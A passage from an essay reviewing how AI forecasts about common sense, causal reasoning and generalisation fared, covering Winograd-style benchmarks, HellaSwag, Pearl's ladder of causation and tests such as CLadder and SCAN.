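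Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the early ones, at about three an hour, and the standard set contains only 273 sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) were well placed to tell the history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, since three of the five had helped to create the test or had done much to beat it. At the only competition, in 2016, six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken from books and articles, which were similar to schemas but easier to collect, and the best program got 58 per cent.

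At about this time Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, attended a conference where a panel of famous researchers mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He writes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one panellist suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. Another named Winograd schemas, on which a recent result had been between 50 and 60 per cent, and said that "in the next two years, we will not get 80, 90% on that".

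Yudkowsky reports that a breakthrough came within a few months, and mentions a paper with a score of up to 70 per cent. The advance may have been smaller than it looked, because the only 70 per cent score from 2017 in Kocijan and colleagues' tables is for a modified version of the standard set. A related system from that year scored just 52.8 per cent on the full standard set.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that the forecast had a year left, so the two years ended in late 2018 or soon after. The best score on the full set was then 63.7 per cent, so the panellist was right. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7 per cent in February 2019, and a system built by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent in May. In June another system scored 89 per cent on a related set, and by November the record on the standard set was 90.1 per cent, so the same forecast made for three years would have been wrong.

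Yudkowsky cared more about the silence than about either answer, because people who had been confident about what AI was decades away from doing could hardly name anything it would not do within two years.

### Three more tests

Other researchers were already building larger tests. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains 113,000 questions drawn from video captions. Each gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations. In one, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage. The right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one of the wrong answers is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

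The researchers used a language model to write the wrong endings and chose among them by a process called adversarial filtering. They trained simple programs to tell real endings from fake ones by their style, then replaced the easily spotted fakes with harder ones. They repeated this until the programs did little better than chance. People answered 88 per cent of the finished questions correctly, and the best models fewer than 60 per cent. Two months later, BERT answered over 86 per cent correctly.

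In *HellaSwag*, the same group (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) then investigated how BERT had done it by training and testing it on damaged versions of the questions. When they removed the start of the scene, leaving only the four endings, BERT still got 74.8 per cent. When they kept the scene but shuffled the words within each ending, it lost less than 10 points. With both changes it got 60.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Evidently BERT could often recognise machine-written text without knowing what the story was about.

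The researchers built their new test, HellaSwag, by having the first GPT write the wrong endings and using BERT to filter them. They also added passages from how-to articles. One wrong ending is advice that drivers stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6 per cent, while BERT's score fell to 47.3 per cent.

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues did something similar for Winograd schemas in *WinoGrande* (2019). They paid people online to write 44,000 problems, then used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. A problem probably contained a giveaway if at least three-quarters of the classifiers that judged it got it right. In one such problem, a man could climb only beginners' walls because "he" was weak, and a program can solve this by matching two unflattering words, "beginners'"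 and "weak". The researchers removed up to 500 such problems at a time, leaving about 12,000.

| Test | Chance | People | Best early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (standard set) | 50% | 92% | 58% (2016 competition, on similar problems) | 72.5% (May 2019); 90.1% (November 2019) |
| SWAG | 25% | 88% | Under 60% (August 2018) | Over 86% (October 2018) |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 95.6% | 47.3% (May 2019) | 95.3% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
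| WinoGrande | 50% | 94% | 79.1% (2019) | 91.2% (2021, trained on the test's own examples); 87.5% (GPT-4, March 2023) |

HellaSwag also estimated that reaching human level simply by pretraining larger models would take a billion hours (more than 100,000 years) on a good graphics card of the time, unless methods improved. Running at top speed, such a card would perform about $5 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in that time. Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4, which matched people on the test, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$. The agreement is partly luck, since no card runs at top speed all the time and methods did improve. Still, by 2023 a company could afford an amount of computation that had sounded absurd in 2019.

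### Whether the models had common sense or shortcuts

Kocijan and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, accept that programs have largely beaten the Winograd test, but do not think the programs acquired common sense, which Marcus had named as missing in 2018. They say the test met two of its three aims, since people found it easy and it was easy to mark, but failed to be an adequate test of common sense. In their view, the mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, a machine must too.

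In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations could answer 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A system can guess that "it" is the roof because people repair roofs much more often than trees. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, remaining clues to the answers, and test material in the training data. When they corrected for these, the scores dropped significantly. Systems that gave the right answer also often failed to pick the right explanation for it.

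WinoGrande also had faults. In one item, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the test-taker must choose whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, even though the answer is already in the sentence.

The easy sentences can't account for much of the improvement, though. A program that got all 37 of them right and guessed the other 236 would average

$$\frac{37 + 118}{273} \approx 57\%,$$

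which is roughly what the winner of the 2016 competition scored. To reach 90 per cent, a program also has to get most of the others right. It might do so through subtler giveaways or through memory, so the calculation does not prove that it has common sense. But it does exclude the simplest explanation.

GPT-3 is better evidence because it got 88.3 per cent on the standard set of pronoun problems with no extra training for the task. Elazar and colleagues studied systems that had trained on such problems, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis does not cover models without that training.

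OpenAI found 132 of the Winograd schemas in GPT-3's training data, in a different format. But the model's score on the problems that OpenAI considered free of overlap with that data was only about 2.6 per cent lower than on the full test.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis about the test in February 2011. He predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem without making progress on understanding language. He said this eight years before AI systems passed the test, so he wasn't changing his standard after the fact. His objection describes the record-breaking systems of 2019 quite well, since they had trained on thousands of pronoun problems, but it doesn't describe GPT-3, which OpenAI built to predict text of every kind.

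Yudkowsky gives a more general reason for caution. People are often unsure how much thought a task requires, so the impressive tasks that machines manage first will tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated most. He was thinking of chess, but the argument applies equally well to Winograd schemas. A test that machines have beaten is likely to be easier than its designers believed, even if the machines have also improved a great deal.

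Rewording the questions is a more direct check, in the spirit of Marcus's objection to the program that played Breakout. *WinoWhat* (2025) rewords 1,267 WinoGrande problems. Every model tested did worse on the new versions, though having seen the originals in training made little difference. The models were openly available ones, weaker than the best of the time. Part of their skill evidently depended on how the sentences were phrased, which counts against calling it common sense. However, rewording can also make a sentence harder or less clear, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

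HellaSwag proposed a stricter standard: the underlying task is solved only when nobody can build a harder version by setting the latest models against each other. The paper's own method requires a language model to write endings that people find ridiculous but other models rate as plausible. That was easy with the first GPT, which wrote a lot of nonsense, but current models rarely write anything so plainly wrong. It has therefore become hard to build another HellaSwag, at least by that method.

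### Trick questions

Newer tests therefore rely on trick questions written by people. SimpleBench, released in 2024, has about 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday situations. In one, somebody drops ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes, and the test-taker has to say how many whole cubes are left at the end. The question includes enough numbers for a calculation, but the answer is none because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg.

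A small group of people averaged about 84 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 18 per cent in 2024, although it could have explained that ice melts in a hot pan. By November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76 per cent. Companies have since released several generations of models, so the gap has probably narrowed further or closed.

On questions like this, a model typically fails to use information it has learned. It solves a familiar problem that the question resembles and misses the detail that makes this one different. Asked a famous riddle with the catch removed, it may still give the original answer. People make the same sort of mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, overlooking that the ark was Noah's.

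However, a model's having the relevant fact is little help to someone relying on its answer if the answer is wrong. Kocijan and colleagues have a point when they say that what matters is whether a system uses common sense consistently. They also argued that short multiple-choice questions could never settle the matter, and suggested testing systems with free-form answers, long documents and new tasks explained in words. People have since used chatbots in all these ways on an enormous scale. The chatbots still make silly mistakes, but a system with no common sense at all could not handle the requests people make on an ordinary day.

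### Scoring the two routes

Etzioni and Gunning were right that machines in 2018 lacked common sense. The 2016 competition and the first scores on SWAG and HellaSwag leave little doubt of this. The experiments with scrambled endings show that even BERT's good score overstated its ability.

Bengio's claim that common sense would emerge from learning has held up for everyday questions put in words. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had no separate store of common-sense facts, and neither began as a common-sense project. LeCun's version of the claim has held up too, except that he expected the knowledge to come from video. Bengio also had doubts about text, telling Ford that a computer would find it hard to understand words unless the sentences were connected to real things, such as images or objects that a robot could handle.

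So both men were right that general learning would be enough for common sense, but wrong about which material it would first be learned from. It is still unclear whether the same knowledge is enough for a robot that has to pack the suitcase. Test scores also don't show whether a model works out its answers in anything like the way a person does.

The opposite claim, that common sense needed a dedicated programme, has not held up. Etzioni's own institute supplied some of the best evidence against it. In September 2019 it announced that Aristo, its science program that used to get a D, had correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Most of the improvement came from BERT and similar language models, which other organisations had built for general use.

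Etzioni, though, claimed only that nobody had data suggesting common sense could emerge, not that it was impossible. That was a fair summary of the evidence when he talked to Ford, but it was outdated within about a year. He also said what would change his mind, which few of the other researchers did.

He was also right to want a benchmark first. Researchers at the Allen Institute helped to create SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and DARPA's programme paid for part of WinoGrande. Without these tests, it would have been much harder to see how fast models improved and how much they relied on shortcuts.

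One of the two plans in Gunning's paper was close to what happened. Language models learn from text on the web, and they can answer questions about elephants and doorways. But Gunning thought progress would depend on concepts grounded in perception and movement, and for questions in words it did not. He also imagined common sense as a separate service that other AI systems would consult to check whether their plans were reasonable. The companies that built language models never needed to make one, since the same model handles both common-sense questions and other tasks.

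## Cause and effect

Etzioni's question about the plant is partly about an action, since somebody has to move the pot before the leaves get more light. Judea Pearl thought the deep learning of 2018 could not handle questions about actions in general, and that more data would not help. Bengio and Marcus also named causation as a bottleneck, but Pearl's claim was stronger. He told Ford that he was describing "theoretical limitations", not giving an opinion, and in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) he called the point "a mathematical fact".

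Pearl based his claim of a bottleneck on a mathematical fact, but the claim also depends on what machines learn from.

### Seeing, intervening and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions about the world into three levels.

| Level | Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | $P(y \mid x)$ | The probability that Y is y, given that we observe X to be x | How likely is a customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss? |
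| Intervening | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | The probability that Y will be y if we set X to x | What will happen if we double the price? |
| Imagining | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | The probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′ | What would Joe earn if he had finished college, given that he left after two years and what he earns now? |

The $do$ means that X is set to a value, not just observed to have it. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Questions on the top level are counterfactuals, which are about what would have happened if something had been different.

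Pearl's favourite test case is a firing squad. Two riflemen fire if and only if their captain gives a signal, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner.

If a bystander sees that one rifleman has not fired, they can infer that the captain didn't signal, so the other rifleman hasn't fired either and the prisoner is alive. If somebody jams the first man's rifle beforehand, his failure to fire is no evidence of what the captain did, and the prisoner still dies if the captain signals. A counterfactual question is whether a prisoner who died would have lived if the first man had refrained. To answer it, we infer from the death that the captain signalled, then keep the signal but suppose that the first man didn't fire. The other man still fires, so the prisoner still dies.

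Pearl put deep learning on the lowest level. In the interview published by Packt Publishing, he called it curve fitting, and said he meant this as a description and not an insult. A network fits a very complicated function to a cloud of points. He wrote in his paper that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not met before, such as a ban on cigarettes. Changing the network's objective would make no difference as long as that objective was a property of the observed data. He told Ford that reinforcement learning went a little further, but that it taught a machine only about actions it had seen.

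Pearl argued that machines needed a causal model, a representation of which things affect which. He draws such a model as a diagram whose arrows represent assumptions, and uses data to fill in the numbers. He expected neural networks to be an essential component of systems with causal models, but concluded that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines".

### Two coins

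Let X be a fair coin, and let Y be another coin that shows the same face 90 per cent of the time. Somebody who watches them for long enough will see this:

| | Y heads | Y tails |
|---|---|---|
| X heads | 45% | 5% |
| X tails | 5% | 45% |

At least two arrangements would produce the table. Perhaps somebody tosses X, and a mechanism then turns Y to match, failing one time in ten. Or perhaps somebody tosses Y, and the mechanism turns X to match. Writing 1 for heads, both arrangements give

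$$P(X=1, Y=1) = 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45,$$

and they agree on the other three entries as well.

Now someone puts X heads up by hand. If X drives Y, then $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.9$. If Y drives X, turning X over does nothing to Y, and the probability is 0.5. Someone who has watched a billion tosses knows the table very precisely but still can't tell which figure is right. Setting X to heads twenty times would give them a good idea, since the expected number of heads on Y is 18 if X drives Y and 10 if Y drives X.

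Even a randomised trial can't always show whether a treatment caused a particular patient's death. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes two imaginary populations of patients. In the first, a treatment has no effect. In the second, it saves half the patients, who would have died without it, and kills the other half, who would have lived. A randomised trial would find in both populations that half the treated patients recover and so do half the untreated. But a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first population, while in the second she would have lived without the treatment.

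Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity is the norm. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers systems of mechanisms, each of which sets one variable according to other variables and chance. For almost every such system, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the higher levels open. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021), by two members of the same team, proves a version in which the exceptions are negligible in a different mathematical sense.

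The theorem applies to inference without assumptions. Suppose that a symptom Z affects both whether patients take a drug (X) and whether they recover (Y). If nothing else affects both, then

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z),$$

and plain observation can supply every quantity on the right. The formula looks at patients with the same symptom who took the drug, and then averages over how common each symptom is. The data can't confirm that nothing else affects both, so somebody has to know it or assume it.

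A wrong assumption can have serious consequences. In another of their invented examples, survival is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who didn't. Yet 25 per cent of all patients would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 per cent if no one did. The patients who took the drug did better because they were the ones it suited.

Under mild assumptions, observation can sometimes reveal which way a causal arrow points, though not with two coins alone. For example, if two things are unrelated to each other but both are correlated with a third, the third is probably their effect. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible.

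### From the theorem to the bottleneck

To get from the theorem to a claim about AI, Pearl needed several more steps:

- Observation alone does not settle what an action would do, or what would have happened otherwise.
- Deep learning systems have only observations to learn from.
- So they cannot answer such questions, except by luck.
- Human-level AI has to answer them.
- So deep learning will not lead to human-level AI unless researchers combine it with causal models.

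The theorem proves only the first statement on the list. It contains nothing about neural networks, so whether it limits a particular network depends on where that network's data came from.

In January 2018 Pearl described seven tasks as beyond the reach of "current machine learning systems". In the version he later prepared for the Association for Computing Machinery (Pearl, 2018), he changed this phrase to "associational learning systems". The later claim is much easier to defend, since a system that learns only associations is limited to associations by definition. But it leaves open whether deep learning has to be such a system.

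Calling deep learning curve fitting does not settle this either, because a network could fit a curve from experimental results to the effects of actions. It could, for example, train on thousands of records of experiments with pairs of coins, each labelled with the effect of a further action. In Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, a researcher describes becoming more open-minded after learning that transformers, the networks behind language models, can in principle represent any computer program. This means that the architecture does not prevent transformers from reasoning about causes, though the result doesn't show that one has learned to.

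### What text contains

The argument's weak premise is that deep learning systems have only observations to learn from. This was reasonable for a network that sorted photographs, but language models learn from text, which includes descriptions of experiments. Suppose the training text includes a report that someone turned coin X over by hand and coin Y did not change. That report would show that X does not affect Y. A network that predicts words from other words is still learning associations, but they are associations among sentences, some of which describe interventions and counterfactuals.

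Pearl changed his view soon after ChatGPT appeared. His co-author Dana Mackenzie (2023) quotes him in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* as saying "I have had to reconsider my proof". Pearl had not taken into account that the training text might itself contain causal information. When Mackenzie asked whether AI was still on the lowest level of Pearl's ladder of causation, Pearl said that this had changed and that the restrictions no longer held, because the data were text. He added that a network trained on data from actual firing squads could not even understand the question.

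Passive data differ from observational data. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper don't become observational when someone reads the paper instead of writing it. They asked how much a network could learn about experimenting just by studying other people's experiments.

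The researchers built simulated worlds with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the best action to raise a particular variable. A network learned to imitate records of the expert's actions without acting in the worlds. D never influenced E in these records, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new worlds where the strongest influence on E ran through D. It did the experiments, used the new link and got close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

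Another experiment used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, trained only to predict the next word. It played a text game with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The model could alter an object to make it unique in some way, see whether choosing it earned a reward, and use what it found in a final round. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the secret feature was always one of the same two, but in the test it was the third. Chinchilla could still find it, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

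These results refute the claim that passive training can never produce a general strategy for finding causes. They are weaker evidence about what language models do in ordinary use, because the worlds were tiny and allowed few experiments, and the researchers selected the examples in the prompt for how well they worked. The network in the five-variable worlds also had to intervene when tested, because observation alone was not enough to identify the causes.

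The theorem is a more serious problem for LeCun's hope that machines would learn how the world works from video, which rarely comes with an explanation of what caused what. But many videos show people pushing, dropping and breaking things, so they contain many interventions.

### Machines that act

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the premise either, since a machine that tries things is intervening. Bareinboim and colleagues list it on the middle level. Pearl told Mackenzie that he would put it at "level one and three-fourths". A program may learn from many games of chess that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but he thought it couldn't infer anything about a third move it had never tried. He also thought it couldn't work out what would happen if it did two things together after trying each separately.

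This is true of a program that only keeps a score for every action. A program with a model of its surroundings can do better, and AlphaZero had one because its programmers gave it the rules of the game, which supports Pearl. But in 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned its own model of how moves change a game, without anyone supplying the causal structure. It played Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, using the model to look ahead through lines of play it had never tried.

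Pearl's example of an untried action was a ban on cigarettes, which he told Ford had never happened. But Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004, and people wrote about the smuggling that followed. For most policies, someone has recorded the results of something similar. Language models can draw on those records, and many now also take actions themselves. A model that changes a line of code and reruns a failing test is doing a small experiment, and companies use reinforcement learning to make models better at this.

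In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) concluded that a system must have learned a causal model if it continues to make good decisions after many kinds of changes to its surroundings. They reasoned that an observer could reconstruct such a model from the system's decisions alone.

In the two-coin example, an agent wins a pound for guessing Y correctly without seeing either coin. It knows that with probability $q$ somebody will set X to heads, and that otherwise somebody will set Y to tails. If X drives Y, the chance of heads on Y is $0.9q$, so a good agent switches its guess from tails to heads once $q$ passes about 0.56. If Y drives X, the chance is only $0.5q$, so the agent never has a reason to switch. An observer who raises $q$ in small steps and notes where the guess changes learns whether X drives Y, and how strongly, without looking inside the agent.

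Richens and Everitt proved that a procedure of this kind recovers all the relevant causes and the links between them for almost all decision tasks of the type they studied. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstructed model is slightly inaccurate.

Pearl argued in 2018 that a machine needs a causal model to cope when conditions change, and Richens and Everitt come close to proving it. But their theorem holds for any training method, which weakens another part of his case. If a network trained in the usual way copes well enough, it has acquired a causal model without anyone building one in.

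The theorem requires good decisions after changes to every relevant variable, and no experiment has shown that an existing network copes that well. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as predictions. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends it to decisions that do. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a related argument about agents that can reach many goals.

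### Reciting or reasoning

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman of Microsoft and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several causal tasks. In one, the models had to say which of two named quantities, such as altitude and temperature, affects the other. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports 97 per cent accuracy on this task, 13 points better than the best earlier method, and 92 per cent on a set of counterfactual questions, a gain of 20 points. The models were right 86 per cent of the time about whether an event in a short story was a necessary or sufficient cause of the outcome.

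In the comparison on pairs of quantities, the earlier methods and the language models used different information. The earlier methods searched measurements for statistical signs of which quantity affected the other, while the language models worked from the quantities' names. The models could therefore have relied on facts found in geography textbooks, such as that it gets colder higher up.

Matej Zečević and colleagues made this objection in a 2023 paper that called language models "causal parrots". They argued that the models pick up correlations between causal facts and the sentences that describe them, and then repeat the sentences. In an earlier paper, which Lampinen and colleagues quote, members of the same group argued that models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data" and that nobody should expect them to generalise.

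Reciting causal knowledge learned from text can be useful. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never seen the data, and Pearl himself compared language models to pupils whose teachers had learned everything from books. But recitation fails when the causal structure is new, so the better tests of causal reasoning use invented facts.

Zhijing Jin, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues built one of these, CLadder, in 2023. A program produces a small causal diagram with made-up probabilities, turns it into a short story and calculates the right answer. The test has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering Pearl's three levels. GPT-4 answered about 62 per cent correctly, not much better than guessing, and about 70 per cent when the prompt set out the steps of a causal calculation.

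In the Causal Bandits Podcast episode *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, host Alex Molak told Pearl in 2024 that models did much worse when such problems used bare variables instead of familiar objects. That suggests the models were relying on information from their training, although Molak noted that people do much the same. The CLadder scores are also a poor guide to current models, because many of the questions need several steps of arithmetic, and models that write out their reasoning have become far better at that since 2024.

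Finding causes by experiment is harder to do by reciting memorized text. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) used a version of the "blicket detector", a device from research on how children learn about causes. The detector responds when the right objects are placed on it, and the player tries objects to work out which ones matter. Under a disjunctive rule, any one of the right objects sets it off. Under a conjunctive rule, it needs several at once, so testing objects one at a time doesn't show which ones matter.

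Earlier studies had mostly shown adults a limited set of results, and the adults struggled with conjunctive rules. In the new experiment, adults chose their own tests and did substantially better, though conjunctive rules still took them more tests. Some of the best language models came close to people at identifying the right answer, but they often chose less efficient tests, and conjunctive rules were harder for them too.

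The models could not have learned from any text which objects mattered, since that depended on the experiment. They had probably read about blicket detectors and may have learned a strategy that way, but they still had to apply it to results they had not seen, so recitation can't be the whole explanation. However, their inefficient tests show that in mid-2026 some of the strongest models were worse than ordinary adults at a basic part of science, at least in this game.

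Some evidence also comes from inside a network, in an experiment by Li and colleagues that Richens and Everitt discuss. The researchers trained a GPT model only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered position, even for positions outside its training data. A network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which would not behave like that. The experiment shows that training on sequences can produce such a representation, but Othello is much simpler than the world that people write about, so it does not show what large language models generally contain.

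### Pearl after ChatGPT

Pearl tested ChatGPT on the firing squad problem. He told Mackenzie that it first responded that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it gave what he called an A+ answer, explaining that the other soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. He was impressed, but thought it had no causal model of its own and would need coaching from scratch on another problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations.

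In 2024 he said on the podcast that the three levels did not constrain language models, because such systems copy the causal models of the people who wrote the text and mix them into "a salad of associations". He admitted that he didn't know how this worked and recommended experiments. For these he preferred the firing squad example to large benchmarks, because it has four variables and he could be sure of the right answer.

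Pearl still does not believe that language models lead to human-level AI. According to a summary of *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), Sam Harris's January interview with him on Making Sense, he holds that human-level AI will take breakthroughs in causal reasoning that more data and computation cannot provide. The reason given is again the mathematical limits of the three levels.

This is hard to reconcile with what Pearl told Mackenzie, unless he means that a machine cannot work out causal relations from raw observations alone. That is true, but people can't do it either. Scientists run experiments or bring in assumptions from earlier work, and a machine can do both. Pearl would probably reply that people have something extra. He told Mackenzie that humans are born with a causal model, or a template for one, which they update as they learn, and that ChatGPT had no structure into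 which it could fit new knowledge.

This has aged badly as a claim about behaviour, because leading models can now usually solve a four-variable puzzle without coaching, whether it is about soldiers or inoculations. It remains open as a claim about mechanism, though the mechanism may matter less than Pearl thinks. A commenter in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, observes that a more complicated non-causal model can reproduce what a causal model does. If so, a network could give the right answers without containing anything like Pearl's arrows.

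Pearl was right that the machine learning of 2018 could not reason about untried actions or counterfactuals. The systems that classified images or translated sentences could do neither, and he explained why better than anyone else Ford interviewed.

Pearl's claim that learning from data could not supply the ability to reason about cause and effect without an added causal model has not held up. Language models acquired much of this ability from text, without anyone designing a causal model for them. To his credit, Pearl conceded within a year of ChatGPT's release that his argument had missed this. Wu and Yu's *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* also concludes that models such as GPT-4 refuted his criticism of AI, but adds that his theory of causation keeps its value. The theory is still useful because a hospital that wants to estimate a drug's effect from its records must account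 for what else influenced who took it, whether a person or a language model does the analysis.

The claim that human-level AI needs causal reasoning is undecided. Richens and Everitt give the best reason to believe it, but on their account ordinary training might meet this requirement.

Pearl also told Quanta Magazine that in "maybe 10 years" people would program conceptual models of reality into machines, and that machines would later propose such models themselves and test them against evidence. The ten years end in 2028, but events have not followed the order he expected, because language models took in a great deal of causal knowledge from books and web pages before anyone had programmed it into them.

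## Abstraction and step-by-step reasoning

A model can learn much of what people already know from books and web pages, including about causes, but it can't find there the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. To solve such a problem, a system has to apply what it has learned to new cases. Gary Marcus and Demis Hassabis both told Ford that machines were bad at this. Geoffrey Hinton expected people to stay ahead of machines at reasoning for quite a long time.

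The researchers were talking about several different abilities. Abstraction is forming a rule or concept that leaves out the particulars, so that it covers every case that fits. Compositional generalisation is handling new combinations of familiar parts. Transfer is applying what one has learned in one field to another. Suppose a cook learns to double a recipe by doubling every ingredient. If he can then double the recipe for a soup he has never made, he has abstracted the rule. If he can follow the instruction "double it, but halve the salt" the first time he hears it, that is compositional generalisation. If he later uses the same idea of proportion to mix concrete, that is transfer.

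A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A pocket calculator can add any numbers and work out any combination of sums, but its arithmetic doesn't help it with any other task. Step-by-step reasoning means reaching a conclusion through a chain of intermediate results, each depending on earlier ones.

### Even and odd numbers

Marcus's view went back to a 1997 experiment, which he retells in *Deep learning*, his January 2018 critique. He trained small neural networks to copy a number. Each network received the number in binary, with one input unit for the 1s, one for the 2s, one for the 4s and so on, and had to switch on the matching output units. He trained them only on even numbers. They could then copy some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on all the odd ones; given 15, for example, a network output 14.

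The way backpropagation works explains the mistake. It changes the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\,\delta_j\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of the sending unit, $\delta_j$ is the error traced back to the receiving unit, and $\eta$ is a small constant. In an even number the input unit for the 1s is off, so $x_i$ is zero and the weights leading out of that unit never change. The output unit for the 1s should be off in every training example, so it learns to stay off. In binary, 15 is 1111, and the network returns 1110, which is 14. A person would learn one rule for all the digits, but the network learned a separate habit for each.

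Marcus concluded that networks could generalize between their training examples but not beyond the region around those examples, which he called the training space. He traced many of deep learning's other weaknesses to this limit, including its need for large amounts of data.

Babies can do better. In a 1999 experiment that Marcus described to Ford, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to made-up sentences such as "la ta ta" and "ga na na". They then looked longer when they heard "wo fe wo", which breaks the pattern, than "wo fe fe", which keeps it. The syllables were new, so the babies must have picked up the pattern itself.

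The networks of 2017 were far larger than those of 1997 but still easy to mislead. *Deep learning* cites an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on programs that answered questions about a short passage. Jia and Liang added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl" to a passage about quarterbacks in the Super Bowl. Additions like this reduced the average accuracy of 16 programs from 75 to 36 per cent.

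### The dispute over hybrids in 2018

Marcus proposed combining deep learning with symbol manipulation, using neural networks for perception and symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. A symbolic equation such as $f = ma$ gives the right answer for any mass and acceleration, even values nobody has tried. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that children use a similar mixture, remembering irregular past tenses such as "sang" but forming regular ones such as "rouged" by rule. He also wrote that building "microprocessor-like operations" into neural networks could be extremely valuable. He told Ford that he was open to other ways of handling common-sense knowledge, but had not seen one that worked well.

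Hinton thought hybrids were a mistake. In the interview published by Packt Publishing, he compared their supporters to carmakers who admit that electric motors are good and then use one to inject petrol into the engine. In his view, the older school of AI had assumed that because symbols go into a mind and symbols come out, there must be "symbols in-between all the way". He believed that large patterns of neural activity lay between them, which a network represents as long lists of numbers. Reasoning had evolved late in people, and he expected it to come late in AI too, after neural networks had become better than people at "all sorts of other things".

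Hassabis named abstract concepts and transfer as the biggest milestones still ahead. He also wanted machines to manipulate symbols as older AI programs had done, "but using our new techniques", and said that his company was a long way from all of this. He agreed with Marcus about what machines should be able to do, but his approach was closer to Hinton's.

### Jumping twice

In late 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test that isolates compositional generalisation. It uses a tiny language whose 20,910 commands are built from verbs such as "jump", "walk", "run" and "look" and modifiers such as "twice", "left" and "around". The system has to turn each command into a list of actions. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) gives the example "jump after walk left twice", which becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk, jump".

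The test's difficulty depends on which commands are left out of training. When Lake and Baroni left out a random selection, the networks did almost perfectly on them. In a harder version, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, while the other verbs appeared in many combinations. A person who knows "run twice" and learns "jump" can obey "jump twice" at once. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) gives the networks' accuracy as 100 per cent on the random selection and 12.5 per cent on the "jump" version. The networks also did very badly when the test required longer lists of actions than any in training.

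Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017) concludes that the best neural networks of the time lacked the ability, which probably helped to explain why they needed so much data. The test was arguably unfair, because a word seen in only one setting gives little sign of being a verb like "run". A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), therefore used words that the networks had seen in many settings, but the networks still failed on new combinations such as "jump around right".

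SCAN is a narrow test, however. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed it in *Jump to better conclusions*, so that the system had to work out the command from the actions. Networks that did well on the original did not always do well on the reversed version.

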